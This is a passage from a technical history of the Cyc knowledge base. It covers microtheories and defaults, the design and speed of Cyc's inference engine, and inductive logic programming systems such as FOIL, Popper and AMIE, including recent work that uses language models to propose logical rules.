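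Lenat gives an example with `#$Person` itself. A microtheory about infantry combat assumes by default that people are male, so it can include the rule "almost everyone over 30 has a wife". If Cyc copied that rule unchanged into a general context, it would conclude that most women over 30 have wives. The correct translation into a context that is neither military nor mostly male is "almost every male infantry soldier over 30 has a wife".

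Strictly speaking, `#$Person` has kept its meaning, because the assumption about men is a separate statement that the engine can add when it moves the rule. But the engine can add the assumption only if someone has written it down. Otherwise, the next person to use the rule needs to know where it came from before she can tell what it means, just as she would with an ambiguous word.

### Defaults and exceptions

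A context cannot hold all the conditions on its rules, because rules in the same context often depend on different conditions. Lenat lists more than two dozen assumptions behind the rule "if it's raining outside, carry an umbrella", including that the person is alive, has a free hand and isn't running a marathon, that the wind is below hurricane strength, and that umbrellas have been invented. The rule also assumes that the person can use their arms, which is irrelevant to a rule in the same context about wiping your feet on the mat.

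The ontologist therefore enters the short version as a default, which behaves roughly like

`∀x ((Raining ∧ ¬exception(x)) ⇒ carriesUmbrella(x))`

where the engine assumes that x is not an exception unless it has a reason to think otherwise. If it later learns that x can't use their arms, it withdraws the conclusion. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because adding an axiom never makes an earlier conclusion stop following.

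Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In Disney's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, where brooms walk by magic, an umbrella might not need anyone to hold it, so the exception for people without the use of their arms doesn't apply in that context.

When two defaults support opposite conclusions, Cyc collects the arguments on each side and weighs them. All else being equal, it prefers a conclusion drawn from a rule without exceptions. Other preferences are harder to settle, such as the choice Lenat raises between a short argument from a novice and a long one from an expert. He suggests that the answer might vary from context to context.

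Defaults make a large knowledge base far less fragile, but they can also hide an ambiguity. People who can't use their arms are a genuine exception to the umbrella rule, whereas companies seem to be an exception to the rule about mothers only because that rule uses a word in two senses. If somebody records companies as an exception anyway, the engine treats both cases exactly the same way.

### Twelve dimensions

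By 1998 Cyc had thousands of microtheories, and Lenat had concluded that the first version of contexts was inadequate. He proposed to describe each context by its position along 12 dimensions, which he and his colleagues had obtained by merging more than 100 candidates. His example is a context about daytime driving in rural America in the 1920s, which needs five of them:

| Dimension | What it specifies | Value for the example |
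|---|---|---|
| Absolute time | a particular period | the 1920s |
| Type of time | a kind of period | daytime |
| Absolute place | a particular location | America |
| Type of place | a kind of location | rural |
| Culture | what sort of people are involved | – |
| Sophistication and security | who could know this, or may see it | – |
| Topic | what the assertions are about | driving cars |
| Granularity | which sizes and details matter | – |
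| Modality | who believes it, wants it or fears it | – |
| Argument preference | how to settle conflicting arguments | – |
| Justification | whether it rests on proof, observation or faith | – |
| "Let's" | any other local assumptions | – |

Granularity deals with statements that are loose in a way people hardly notice. Cyc's geography microtheory included the assertion that the mainland United States is one continuous piece of land, but Cyc also counted Catalina Island, off the coast of California, as part of that territory. Lenat resolves this by limiting the geography microtheory to regions about the size of a state or larger, so the island doesn't exist in that context.

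Contexts for time were more complicated. Suppose Fred owned a dog called Spot from 1945 to 1950. In a context for things true throughout the 1940s, neither "Fred owns Spot" nor its negation holds. In a context for things true at some point in the 1940s, both hold. Normal reasoning in this second kind of context would lead the engine to contradictions, so Lenat put such contexts in a special class where most rules of inference can't be used.

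Lenat proposed the scheme but reports no trial of it. With only ten values per dimension, it allows a trillion contexts. He hoped that an ontologist would set the values with sliders and buttons, and would usually copy them from a similar assertion. The system would guess most of the rest.

### The cost of choosing

According to Lenat, the first version of contexts made assertions shorter, and an ontologist could often find a similar assertion nearby to copy. But choosing or creating the right microtheory distracted her from the assertion itself, and he admits that placing an assertion could take longer than composing it.

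Mistakes in connecting microtheories could also block inferences without warning. Suppose one microtheory contains the rule that wet metal may rust, and another records that Fred left his steel bicycle in the rain. Someone working in a third microtheory asks whether the bicycle may rust. Unless that microtheory can import both assertions, Cyc won't reach the answer, even though both are in its knowledge base. It gives no error message, because the result is the same as when the knowledge is missing.

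Moving statements between contexts took so much computing that the team allowed only simple cases. Writing out a microtheory's assumptions therefore had little short-term benefit, and people rarely did it. Without those assumptions, the engine couldn't translate a rule like the one about soldiers' wives.

Lenat complains that ontologists saved time by putting a whole file of assertions into one broad microtheory. This produced a few enormous contexts. Even in the free OpenCyc, `HumanActivitiesMt` held more than 2,000 facts about everyday actions, according to Northwestern University's *A Brief Introduction to the OpenCyc Ontology*.

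The number of microtheories still kept growing. *Microtheories* (Yuret, 1997) puts it at over 500. By 2010, ResearchCyc, Cycorp's free version for researchers, had more than 20,000, in a hierarchy up to about 50 levels deep. Lenat had suggested that a knowledge base of n assertions works best with about √n contexts, which would be about 1,500 for the 2.2 million assertions Cyc had in 2006.

"Usability of Upper Level Ontologies" (2010), a study of ResearchCyc by Jordi Conesa, Veda Storey and Vijayan Sugumaran, found that even a trained ontologist could need several minutes to choose a microtheory. That adds little to a rule that takes 80 minutes to write. But the assertions added to Cyc after 2006 took less than five minutes' work each on average, so choosing a microtheory separately for each one could have used up most of that time.

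Whether the effort was worthwhile depends on the problem. Contexts work well for fiction, dates, places and other people's beliefs, where it is usually clear which context a statement belongs to. Lenat says that Cyc could not have become so large without them. This is plausible, because a knowledge base without contexts could have kept only one of the two answers about Dracula.

Microtheories help less with a word like "person". The biologist and the lawyer can each have one, and the contradiction about Acme disappears as long as nobody needs both. But a program for probate lawyers has to know about both biological parents and companies that are left money in wills. If its microtheory inherits from the other two, the contradiction comes back. Someone can prevent this with a lifting rule that translates the lawyer's `Person` into a different term, but first she has to notice that the two microtheories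 use the word differently. Anyone who notices that could split the term instead.

Yuret objected more broadly that cutting one large knowledge base into hundreds of microtheories risked making each of them as brittle as an expert system. Yuret also asked how the system would select a microtheory for a given question, and found no answer in the published reviews of Cyc.

People usually resolve ambiguous words without effort. If Fred tells a waiter that he wants some chips, nobody thinks of wood chips. Lenat lists seven things that speakers draw on, including what they have just said, where they are, what each knows about the other and what they have been through together. His 12 dimensions deal mainly with two of the seven, general knowledge and common-sense rules of thumb. He left the other five to a separate theory of conversation.

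He did have an idea for getting Cyc to choose contexts by itself. If an assertion mentions a car, the system can look up when cars were invented and rule out every earlier period. This works because cars have a date of invention, but nothing similar about the term `Person` shows whether its writer was thinking about biology or law.

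## 1989 to 2010: reasoning fast enough over millions of axioms

An assertion in the right microtheory was still useless if Cyc took too long to find it among millions of others. Lenat estimated that 40 to 50% of the project's effort went into the inference engine, which did this searching. Excluding that effort would reduce the labour per assertion in the 2023 figures from eight minutes to four or five.

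Much of the difficulty came from the team's decision to use a language in which they could write anything that people say.

### What people can say

One of Lenat's favourite examples came from *Romeo and Juliet*. When Juliet drank the potion, what did she think Romeo would think on hearing that she was dead? She expected him to know from the friar's letter that she was only asleep. To represent this, a knowledge base needs to put Romeo's belief inside Juliet's. Logicians use the term "modal" for expressions such as "believes that", "wants" and "possibly", which apply to whole statements. A predicate in ordinary first-order logic applies only to objects, such as Juliet or the potion.

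Cycorp ranks logical languages from the least expressive to the most, which is also roughly from fastest to slowest:

| Language | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | whole statements, with no internal structure | if P, then Q |
| Restricted first-order logic | variables and a limited set of relations | Fido is a dog and dogs are mammals, so Fido is a mammal |
| Full first-order logic | any nesting of "for all" and "there exists" | anyone released from prison had an earlier trial for a still earlier crime |
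| Second-order logic | variables for properties and relations | in what way are x and y related? |
| Higher-order logic | statements about statements | rule x is older than rule y, but a novice entered it |

Cycorp's use of "higher-order" is broad, since logicians normally treat "believes that" as a separate extension.

Other projects used less expressive logics. *Converting the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology to Typed First-order Form* (2023), a paper on SUMO, calls first-order logic a good compromise between expressiveness and efficiency. Cycorp rejected this compromise, and claimed that higher-order logic can capture any argument a person could make in English and carry it out automatically.

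### Limits on every program

Some of this is mathematically impossible. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid, meaning true in every interpretation. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes this as ending a hope, dating back to Leibniz, that all of mathematics might reduce to mechanical calculation.

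A program can still find a proof of any conclusion that follows from a set of first-order axioms. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that such a proof always exists, so a program that lists all possible proofs one after another will eventually reach it. But if the conclusion does not follow, the program may never stop (University of Exeter lecture notes).

Suppose a knowledge base has the rule that every person has a mother who is also a person, and someone asks whether Fred had a pirate ancestor. The engine can check his mother, then her mother, and so on, because the rule always supplies another woman to check. After an hour, nobody can tell from the search alone whether the next step would find a pirate. A programmer can block this loop, but no program can recognise every search that will never end.

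Second-order logic has stricter limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) illustrates what it adds with the principle of induction:

`∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) ⇒ X(y+1))) ⇒ ∀y X(y))`

Here X stands for any property of numbers. If 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. With two more axioms about counting, this axiom fixes the structure of the whole numbers completely, which no set of first-order axioms can do. But it doesn't fix which objects the numbers are, so even this extra power would not settle what `Person` refers to.

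The drawback is that no proof system can prove everything that follows in second-order logic. For every statement of arithmetic, either the statement or its negation follows from a short list of second-order axioms. If a program could list everything that follows from those axioms, it could answer any question in arithmetic by waiting for one of the two to appear. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out. The logician Leon Henkin later restored completeness by letting "all properties" mean all those in a chosen collection, but under that reading second-order axioms can no longer single out the whole numbers.

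Cycorp's claim therefore cannot be true of every argument. But these theorems do not explain why Cyc was slow, because they apply to every program and mostly concern cases that would rarely come up in a question about dogs or umbrellas. The deduction about a daughter's first step needs only first-order logic and about six steps, but those steps are hard to find.

### Ten rules and six steps

Suppose ten rules could apply at each step. There are ten ways to begin, each with ten ways to continue, and so on. With b usable rules at each step, the number of chains of d steps is

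`b × b × … × b = bᵈ`

The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a million chains per second.

| Usable rules per step | Steps | Chains | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 64 | less than a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 6 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 20 | 6 | 64 million | about a minute |
| 100 | 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 10 | 12 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 10 | 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 million years |

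Faster computers add only a few steps to a chain of reasoning. Cycorp says that computers have become more than 100,000 times faster since 1970. If ten rules can be used at each step, a computer 100,000 times faster can search only five steps further in the same time.

Adding knowledge can also make a program slower. If the knowledge base doubles in size and the number of usable rules at each step goes from 10 to 20, a six-step search takes 64 times as long. This was a problem for Lenat's knowledge pump, which assumed that learning would get easier as the knowledge base grew. Repairing ambiguous terms can slow the search too. If an ontologist splits `Person` into `HumanBeing` and `LegalPerson`, some chains of reasoning need an extra step to get from one term to the other. With 10 usable rules per step, each extra step makes the search take ten times as long.

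Many of the rules that apply to a question are irrelevant to it. *Controlling Search in Very Large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (Sharma, Witbrock and Goolsbey, 2016) gives the example of asking Cyc which events take place during a birthday party. One of Cyc's rules, about molecules absorbing photons, concluded that one type of event is part of another. The question had the same form, so the engine could start reasoning about photons. The rule's constraints didn't prevent this, because they required only a type of situation, and a birthday party is one.

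### Two versions of each assertion

At first the team looked for one language that was both expressive and fast. Lenat and Marcus call this a trap, since a fast general method for higher-order logic probably doesn't exist. By 1989 the team had instead separated what Cyc should know from how it should compute with that knowledge.

Ontologists write each assertion once, in CycL. The system also stores it in one or more other forms, each with its own reasoning program. One program solves sets of linear equations, another applies the quadratic formula, and another balances chemical equations. Most of the ontologists couldn't program. Lenat compared them to the Eloi in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, and the programmers to the Morlocks, who ran the machinery underground.

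Some of the gain came from giving common patterns a name. In ordinary first-order logic, "dogs have four legs" needs a variable for the dog, four more for the legs, and six conditions to ensure that no two of the legs are the same. CycL has

`(relationAllExistsCount Dog anatomicalPart Leg 4)`

This has no variables at all, so a program can look it up like a simple fact.

### A table in place of a search

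The program for transitive relations shows how much a special method can save. One such relation is `genls`, which links each category in Cyc's hierarchy to broader ones:

`∀x ∀y ∀z ((genls(x, y) ∧ genls(y, z)) ⇒ genls(x, z))`

Cycorp gives the example of asking whether dogs are at least partly tangible. In the hierarchy, a dozen links lead from `Dog` through `Canine`, `Mammal` and `Animal` up to `PartiallyTangible`. A general theorem prover has to search for that path. If each category had three others directly above it, there would be 3¹², or about 530,000, upward paths of that length.

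A naive prover could also find the same path many times. It can combine three links in two ways, by joining the first two and then adding the third, or by joining the last two and then adding the first. It can combine 12 links in 58,786 ways, all of which lead to the same conclusion.

Cyc's special program works out all such conclusions in advance and stores them in a table. A chain of 12 links connects 13 categories, which make 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs. Once the table contains all 78, the engine can answer the question about dogs in one step. If a pair is missing from the table, the engine can also answer "no" in one step, whereas a general search might never end.

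The table needs a reasonable amount of memory. Sharma and colleagues counted 365,593 categories in Cyc. If each had 50 others above it, the table would need about 18 million entries. Changing the hierarchy is a bigger problem. `Person` had more than 6,700 categories below it, so placing it under a new category could mean adding thousands of entries.

The method depends on the relation being transitive, which Bar-Hillel had doubted of McCarthy's `at`. A violinist's hand is part of the violinist, and the violinist is part of an orchestra, but the hand is not part of the orchestra. If ontologists used a single transitive `partOf` for both cases, the table would list the hand as part of the orchestra. Cyc had 817 transitive relations by 2016, and an ambiguity in any of them could produce false conclusions as quickly as true ones.

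### How the reasoners work together

Cyc had 20 special reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, an average of about 32 new ones a year. Most questions need more than one reasoner, so the reasoners share their results.

Suppose someone asks whether Fred's dog is in Texas. One reasoner applies the rule that pets usually live with their owners, so the question becomes whether Fred lives in Texas. Another looks Fred up in a database and adds that he lives in Austin. The reasoner for transitive relations then finds in its table that Austin is in Texas. At each stage the system compares the reasoners that could make progress and runs the most efficient one. It interrupts any reasoner that runs longer than its own estimate.

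According to Cycorp, this takes up about 90% of the engine's time. Another 9% goes on rules about tactics, such as when to stop trying to prove a statement and try to disprove it instead. The last 1% goes on rules about whether to change the whole strategy. In Lenat's example from calculus, integrating by parts twice in a row is fine, but needing to do it a third time probably means the approach is wrong. Rules like this are about the reasoning itself, so they need an expressive language.

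A more expressive language could also make reasoning faster. In 2005 a team at Cycorp translated about 90% of the knowledge base into first-order logic and tried three general theorem provers on it. They concluded that common sense didn't strictly require higher-order logic, but that higher-order logic made reasoning much more efficient. This is probably because a statement such as "`genls` is transitive" can tell Cyc's engine to look up answers in a table, whereas in the translation it becomes one more rule to search with.

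### The theorem prover

Cyc also had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any problem, but the system used it only as a last resort. Lenat, who called the prover an "attractive but useless nuisance", disclosed in a 2023 footnote that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. The team looked further back and found that this had been happening for decades. In about 2013 they quietly switched the prover off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

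If the queries were independent, a million failures in a row would put the prover's success rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. But the prover only received questions that every other reasoner had failed to answer, and presumably many of them had no answer in the knowledge base, so the failures don't show how it would have done on ordinary questions.

General provers elsewhere did better on smaller knowledge bases. TPTP's *Knowledge-based Reasoning in SUMO and Cyc* describes how researchers converted problems from both ontologies to first-order form, with some loss, and added them to a standard library for testing provers. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) says the provers Vampire and E work efficiently on large ontologies, partly because they select the axioms likely to matter before they start searching. One remaining limit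 it lists is that a search may never end.

With the prover switched off, other parts of Cyc's engine still chained rules together, but Cyc had lost the one component meant to cover whatever the special methods missed. An ontologist could add a good axiom and Cyc might never use it, because no reasoner could combine it with other axioms in the time allowed.

Cyc's need for new reasoners weakens its claim to generality. Lenat and Marcus write that in a new application, Cyc sometimes got the right answers but took unacceptably long. The team would then show Cyc's reasoning to human experts and ask how they worked so quickly. This often led to a new reasoner, which somebody had to program. Builders of expert systems had relied on the same kind of interview, and it had the same weakness, because some of the experts could only reply that they just knew. Even if Cyc had learned to read new axioms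 from books, as Lenat planned, it might still have needed programmers before it could use them quickly.

### Experts also use special methods

Lenat's defence was that people don't reason from first principles either. A chemist balancing an equation, for example, uses a technique specific to that task. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, traces this idea back to Lenat's work on Eurisko, when he thought that people avoid exhaustive searches by using heuristics to "jump ahead". The defence is a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligence must consist of one uniform method, because a person with a thousand special tricks can still be generally intelligent.

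Separating knowledge from computation also let other people use the knowledge without Cycorp's reasoners. Northwestern University's *NextKB* describes how a research group there used material from Cyc for decades with its own reasoning engine, which relies more on analogy.

But the chemist learned her technique, perhaps in an afternoon, and could learn another the following week, whereas Cyc's programmers wrote its reasoners for it. For the defence to succeed fully, Cyc would have needed a way to acquire special methods itself.

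Sharma and colleagues had Cyc record the kinds of things each rule had worked for. One rule about locations had succeeded with the University of Minnesota in Minneapolis and with a stadium in Anaheim, so the engine would try it late when someone asked what was inside a leaf cell. They also trained a statistical model on 2.5 million samples from earlier searches to predict which subproblems were likely to have answers. In their data, subproblems with one condition succeeded 94% of the time, and those with two conditions less than 1%.

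They tested both methods on 3,748 questions, leaving out easy ones and allowing five minutes for each:

| Questions | Number | Answered before | Answered after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 307 | 48% | 99% |
| Biology | 1,705 | 64% | 96% |
| Other, including common sense | 1,736 | 26% | 92% |

Cyc also became about 14 times faster on average. Engineers had written the questions for earlier projects or to test the system, so Cyc was more likely to have the knowledge to answer them than it would be for a stranger's questions. Still, the results show that Cyc already had the knowledge to answer most of the questions in the last group and had been failing on them because of its search, not because of missing axioms or ambiguous terms.

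Part of the improvement came from recovering information the ontologists had left out. Whoever wrote the rule about locations was presumably thinking of buildings and cities, but the rule applied to anything with a location. Cyc recorded where the rule succeeded, which gave a rough indication of its intended use. Cyc could learn from such records when to try a rule, but people still had to write the rule.

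## 1990 to 2026: learning logical rules from examples

Cyc's staff would have had far less to write if a program could have worked out general rules from the facts already in the knowledge base. Researchers elsewhere spent most of Cyc's lifetime building such programs. In 1991 the British computer scientist Stephen Muggleton founded the field and called it inductive logic programming (ILP). Induction means inferring general rules from particular facts, the reverse of deduction.

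Cycorp also counted on ILP. In the 2005 paper *Converting Semantic Meta-Knowledge into Inductive Bias*, Cabral, Kahlert and colleagues called it the natural kind of machine learning to eventually drive Cyc's growth. ILP's record is therefore a fairly direct test of Lenat's knowledge pump.

### Learning "grandparent"

A standard exercise in the field is to learn what a grandparent is. The program starts with some background knowledge, here four facts about an invented family:

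`parent(Ann, Bob)`

`parent(Bob, Cara)`

`parent(Bob, Dan)`

`parent(Cara, Eve)`

It also needs positive examples, which are pairs for which the new predicate should be true. Here, Ann is a grandparent of Cara and Dan, and Bob is a grandparent of Eve. The negative examples are pairs for which the predicate should be false: Ann and Bob, Ann and Eve, Cara and Dan, and Dan and Ann. The program has to find a rule that, together with the background knowledge, implies all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

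It builds candidate rules from the predicates it has and tests each one on the seven pairs:

| Conditions for `grandparent(x, y)` | Positive examples covered | Negative examples covered |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |
| `parent(x, y)` | 0 | 1 |
| `parent(x, z)` | 3 | 3 |
| `parent(z, x) ∧ parent(z, y)` | 0 | 1 |
| `parent(x, z) ∧ parent(w, y)` | 3 | 3 |
| `parent(x, z) ∧ parent(z, y)` | 3 | 0 |

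To test the last rule on Bob and Eve, the program substitutes Bob for x and Eve for y, then looks for a z that makes both conditions true. Bob's children are Cara and Dan, and Cara is Eve's parent, so the rule covers this pair. The rule does not cover Ann and Eve, because the only possible z is Bob, who is not Eve's parent.

The last rule doesn't mention anyone in the family, so it also works for families the program has never seen. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, count this among the main strengths of ILP, which can often learn from a few examples and produces rules that people can read.

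### FOIL, Progol and Popper

FOIL, which Ross Quinlan published in 1990, starts with a rule that has no conditions and adds them one at a time. It gives priority to conditions that raise the proportion of positive examples among the cases covered. In the family example, adding `parent(x, z)` raises this proportion from 3 in 7 to 3 in 6, and adding `parent(z, y)` raises it to 3 in 3. If the rule leaves some positive examples uncovered, FOIL starts another rule for them.

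A search like this can stall when two conditions help only in combination, because neither looks worth adding by itself. Pazzani and Kibler extended FOIL to use more kinds of background knowledge. The extended program had to generate and test fewer hypotheses, and the rules it learned were more accurate. This supports Lenat's view that a program learns more easily when it starts with some knowledge.

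Muggleton's Progol (1995) starts with one positive example and collects everything the background knowledge implies about it. For Bob and Eve, this gives four conditions: `parent(x, z)`, `parent(z, y)`, `parent(x, w)` and `parent(v, x)`. Progol then considers only rules made from these conditions, so it has at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations to try. Aleph, a later program based on Progol, became one of the most widely used ILP systems.

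Popper, which Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel published in 2021, learns from its failures. The rule with the single condition `parent(x, y)` covers no positive examples, and adding conditions can only make it cover less, so Popper rules out every longer version without testing it. If a rule covers a negative example, Popper rules out every more general version.

### 87 trillion rules

With one predicate, almost any method would find the rule about grandparents. Suppose instead that the background knowledge has 100 two-place predicates and that a rule may use four variables. Either place can hold any of the four variables, so there are 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 possible conditions. The number of ways to choose five of them is

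`(1,600 × 1,599 × 1,598 × 1,597 × 1,596) / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 87 trillion`

The table gives the figures for shorter rules and for a vocabulary a hundred times as large.

| Conditions in the rule | 100 predicates | 10,000 predicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 million | 13 billion |
| 3 | 681 million | 683 trillion |
| 4 | 272 billion | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 5 | 87 trillion | 8.7 × 10²³ |

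With 100 predicates, testing every rule with five conditions would take nearly three years at a million rules per second. The larger vocabulary multiplies the number of rules by about ten billion, so testing them all would take about 28 billion years, or twice the age of the universe. Many of the candidates are pointless or the same rule with the variables renamed, but leaving those out would not offset that increase. Cyc had nearly 15,000 predicates in 2004.

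Common sense often needs rules of about this length. For example, people are happy to learn that someone they love has achieved something significant. Written as an axiom, this has at least four conditions: x loves y, y did e, e is a significant achievement, and x has learned of e.

No serious program tests every candidate rule. If Popper rules out one of the 1,600 conditions, it eliminates the 271 billion five-condition rules that contain it, but these are only 0.3% of all five-condition rules.

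Restricting the form of a rule reduces the search more. Some systems use templates, such as "P is true of x and y if Q is true of x and z, and R is true of z and y". The rule about grandparents fits this template. With 100 predicates, there are only 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to fill in Q and R, compared with 1.3 million unrestricted rules with two conditions.

The drawback is that a program can't learn a rule that its templates exclude. But if the restrictions are too loose, the search never finishes. Cropper and Dumančić consider this trade-off one of the main obstacles to wider use of ILP. People usually choose the restrictions and also decide which predicates the program may use. Irrelevant predicates make learning worse.

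Learned rules can be long if the vocabulary is small. In 1992 a program called Golem learned rules for comparing the activity of drugs. Under one rule, drug A is better than drug B if the chemical groups attached to each meet about half a dozen conditions on properties such as flexibility. Chemists had supplied the relevant properties in advance. Much as with expert systems, it was easier to succeed in a narrow field than with everything people know.

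### Induction over Cyc

Cyc had one advantage over other knowledge bases because its ontologists had already recorded what kinds of thing each predicate can relate. Cabral and colleagues planned to use these constraints to narrow the search for rules. For example, `hasHeadquartersInRegion` relates an organisation to a region, so a program can skip rules that apply it to a person and a date.

In the best case, each place in each predicate accepts only one of the four variables, so the 100 predicates give 100 possible conditions instead of 1,600. The number of possible rules with five conditions then drops from 87 trillion to 75 million. Much of Cyc's hand-written knowledge might therefore have been worth writing for a learning program to use, as Lenat had hoped.

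In Cyc, however, many categories overlapped without either containing the other, as "monarch" and "male animal" do. Cabral and colleagues put the chance of this at 35% for two randomly chosen categories. A program that treats such categories as separate can miss good rules, while one that merges them loses much of the saving. Cabral and colleagues proposed several remedies but had not yet tested the method.

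Cycorp tried FOIL on Cyc. One difficulty was that FOIL needs negative examples, and knowledge bases mostly record what is true. The team therefore generated guesses by running Cyc's rules backwards. For example, a rule that the employees of a company in Austin live there might produce the guess that a researcher who lives in Austin works for the company. Many of these guesses are plausible but false, which makes them useful negative examples.

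Witbrock, Matuszek and colleagues report in *Knowledge Begets Knowledge* that FOIL produced about 300 rules from ten of Cyc's predicates. In early trials, a reviewer could check about 20 rules an hour. Of the rules checked, 7.5% were correct as they stood and another 35% needed only minor editing. That gives eight or nine usable rules an hour, compared with about three an hour written by human experts.

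A nearly threefold gain would have been valuable, but it still depended on trained reviewers, and Witbrock and colleagues doubted that amateurs would ever review rules well. The trial also used only ten of nearly 15,000 predicates, and somebody had to choose them. If induction worked as well on the rest of the knowledge base, a million rules would take about 60 person-years at eight or nine rules an hour, far less than the 670 implied by the team's estimate of 80 minutes a rule.

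### Mining rules from millions of facts

By 2013, public knowledge bases held millions of simple facts, such as where people were born and whom they married. Older ILP programs were too slow to learn rules from them. That year, Galárraga, Teflioudi and colleagues reported in *AMIE* that one such program, WARMR, took 18 hours on a sample of 47,000 facts, while their own program, AMIE, took four seconds. Another older program, Aleph, had not finished learning rules for some relations after a day.

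AMIE also handled the lack of negative examples in its own way. Suppose it is testing the rule that people live in the country they are citizens of. AMIE assumes that if a knowledge base gives any country of residence for a person, it gives all of them. Say the knowledge base lists 100 citizens of various countries, of whom 40 are recorded as living in their own country, ten are recorded as living elsewhere, and 50 have no country of residence recorded. The ten count against the rule and the 50 don't count, so the rule scores 40/50 = 80%. If AMIE counted every missing fact as false, the rule would score 40%.

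This works well for relations with only one correct answer, such as birthplace. It is riskier for relations such as a person's children, because a knowledge base may list only the famous one.

AMIE learned 138 rules from 948,000 facts in under four minutes. One is that people's academic advisers work at the university those people graduated from. Another is that people are citizens of the place that contains their birthplace:

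`(wasBornIn(x, y) ∧ isLocatedIn(y, z)) ⇒ isCitizenOf(x, z)`

Galárraga and colleagues then checked facts that the rules predicted but the knowledge base didn't contain. The ten best rules made 135,000 such predictions, and 39% were correct. Predicting missing facts is harder than describing known ones, and a list that is 39% correct is useful to someone who will check it. But the rules would be unreliable in a chain of reasoning. If the errors were independent, three predictions in a row would all be correct only 6% of the time.

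Later versions handled more data. Lajus, Galárraga and Suchanek (2020), in *Fast and Exact Rule Mining with AMIE 3*, ran the program on Wikidata, a large public database maintained by volunteers. One rule the program learned was that if a place is in a region and the region is in a country, the place is in that country. The rule correctly predicted more than seven million known facts and scored over 99%, but an ontologist could have quickly written it by hand.

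Lajus and colleagues found that testing a single rule can also be slow. Suppose a rule requires that x and y have the same gender. With a million people, half of them women, 500 billion pairs meet this condition. On one knowledge base, rules like this could take hours to check, and in one case days. Such rules are nearly always bad, so AMIE 3 stops counting once a rule can no longer reach the minimum score. If a rule makes 1,000 correct predictions and the minimum score is 10%, the program can stop after 10,000 pairs.

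AMIE 3 (2020) allows at most two conditions in a rule by default. Even with that limit, there were about 114 million candidate rules for Wikidata, and their count grows with the cube of the number of relations. *Rule2Text* (2025) still used the same limit.

A program can also learn rules only about the subjects its facts cover. It can learn about citizenship from a database of citizens, but to learn that parents smile at a child's first step it would need many recorded examples, and hardly anyone records them.

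### Noise, exceptions and missing predicates

Suppose somebody wrongly lists Ann and Dan as a negative example. A strict learner would have to reject the correct rule about grandparents, and might find a strange one that fits the mistake. Most ILP systems therefore tolerate some incorrect examples. *HyDI*, a 2026 project that learns rules for classifying chemicals, uses a version of Popper that minimises description length, which means weighing the length of the rules against the examples they get wrong. Most systems still treat the background knowledge as correct.

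Real exceptions to a rule look much like mistakes in the data. If 97 of 100 birds in the data can fly, the other three might be penguins or typing errors. A program can keep the rule "birds fly" and accept three errors, but it then treats penguins like other birds. To treat them differently, it needs a second rule and enough examples of penguins to support it. *RLIE* (2025) takes a statistical approach. It uses a language model to generate rules and logistic regression, a standard method for estimating probabilities, to combine them.

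A program may also lack the predicate it needs. Cropper and Dumančić give the example of learning "grandparent" from `mother` and `father` alone. Without `parent`, the program needs four rules, one each for a mother's mother, a mother's father, a father's mother and a father's father. A program that can create its own predicates needs three:

`(inv(x, z) ∧ inv(z, y)) ⇒ grandparent(x, y)`

`mother(x, y) ⇒ inv(x, y)`

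`father(x, y) ⇒ inv(x, y)`

A human reader will recognise `inv` as "parent". The new predicate saves more rules as the chains get longer. Defining great-grandparents would take eight rules without it, and only one more rule with it.

Inventing predicates is hard because the program has to decide when it needs a new one, how many things it should relate, and whether it is worth keeping. AM had to make similar choices when it created mathematical concepts. Most early attempts at predicate invention in ILP failed, and only three of the 17 systems that Cropper and Dumančić compare fully support it.

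An invented predicate has one advantage over `#$Person`, which is that its name doesn't come from an English word, so it has no other senses to cause confusion, at least until somebody renames it. It can still inherit ambiguity from the predicates in its definition. If `mother` covers both adoptive mothers and mothers by birth, so does `inv`.

### Language models as proposers

A person who knows what "grandparent" means doesn't need to search through millions of candidate rules, and neither does a language model. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 therefore had a language model propose the rules but still used a logical program to test them.

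Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, used a language model in place of the part of Popper's method that generates rules. The model suggests a rule, a program written in the logic language Prolog tests it on the examples, and the model uses the errors to try again. They also replaced the predicate names with meaningless ones, much as McDermott had recommended in 1976. Every model they tested still solved all the tasks, but took 1.36 to 1.67 times as many attempts.

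The names therefore helped, but the models could also learn from the pattern of the examples. The models made better use of English names than Cyc's ontologists could. A misleading name might mean the model needs a few extra attempts, but it cannot affect whether a rule passes the test, because Prolog does not use the names' English meanings.

Other projects divided the work differently. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a model that can process both images and text turns its input into logical facts, then proposes the form of a rule. It can get the form right even when some of the details are wrong. Metagol, an older ILP program, searches for rules of that form. In *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026), a language model proposes formulas in first-order logic, and an exact search repairs and simplifies them. *ADVENT* (2026) uses a language model to invent predicates.

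In *Reason Popper-ly* (2026), Popper learns a table of how relations combine. For families, one entry might be that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The system then uses the table to check each step of a language model's reasoning.

The quality of the proposals depends on the model. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on a robot control system, compared several ways of learning rules and found that a small language model with eight billion parameters mostly wrote rules that were too narrow, while a leading model did better. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) found that language models could learn rules for transforming lists about as well as people. They were limited mainly by the difficulty of coming up with good hypotheses and the resources needed to refine them.

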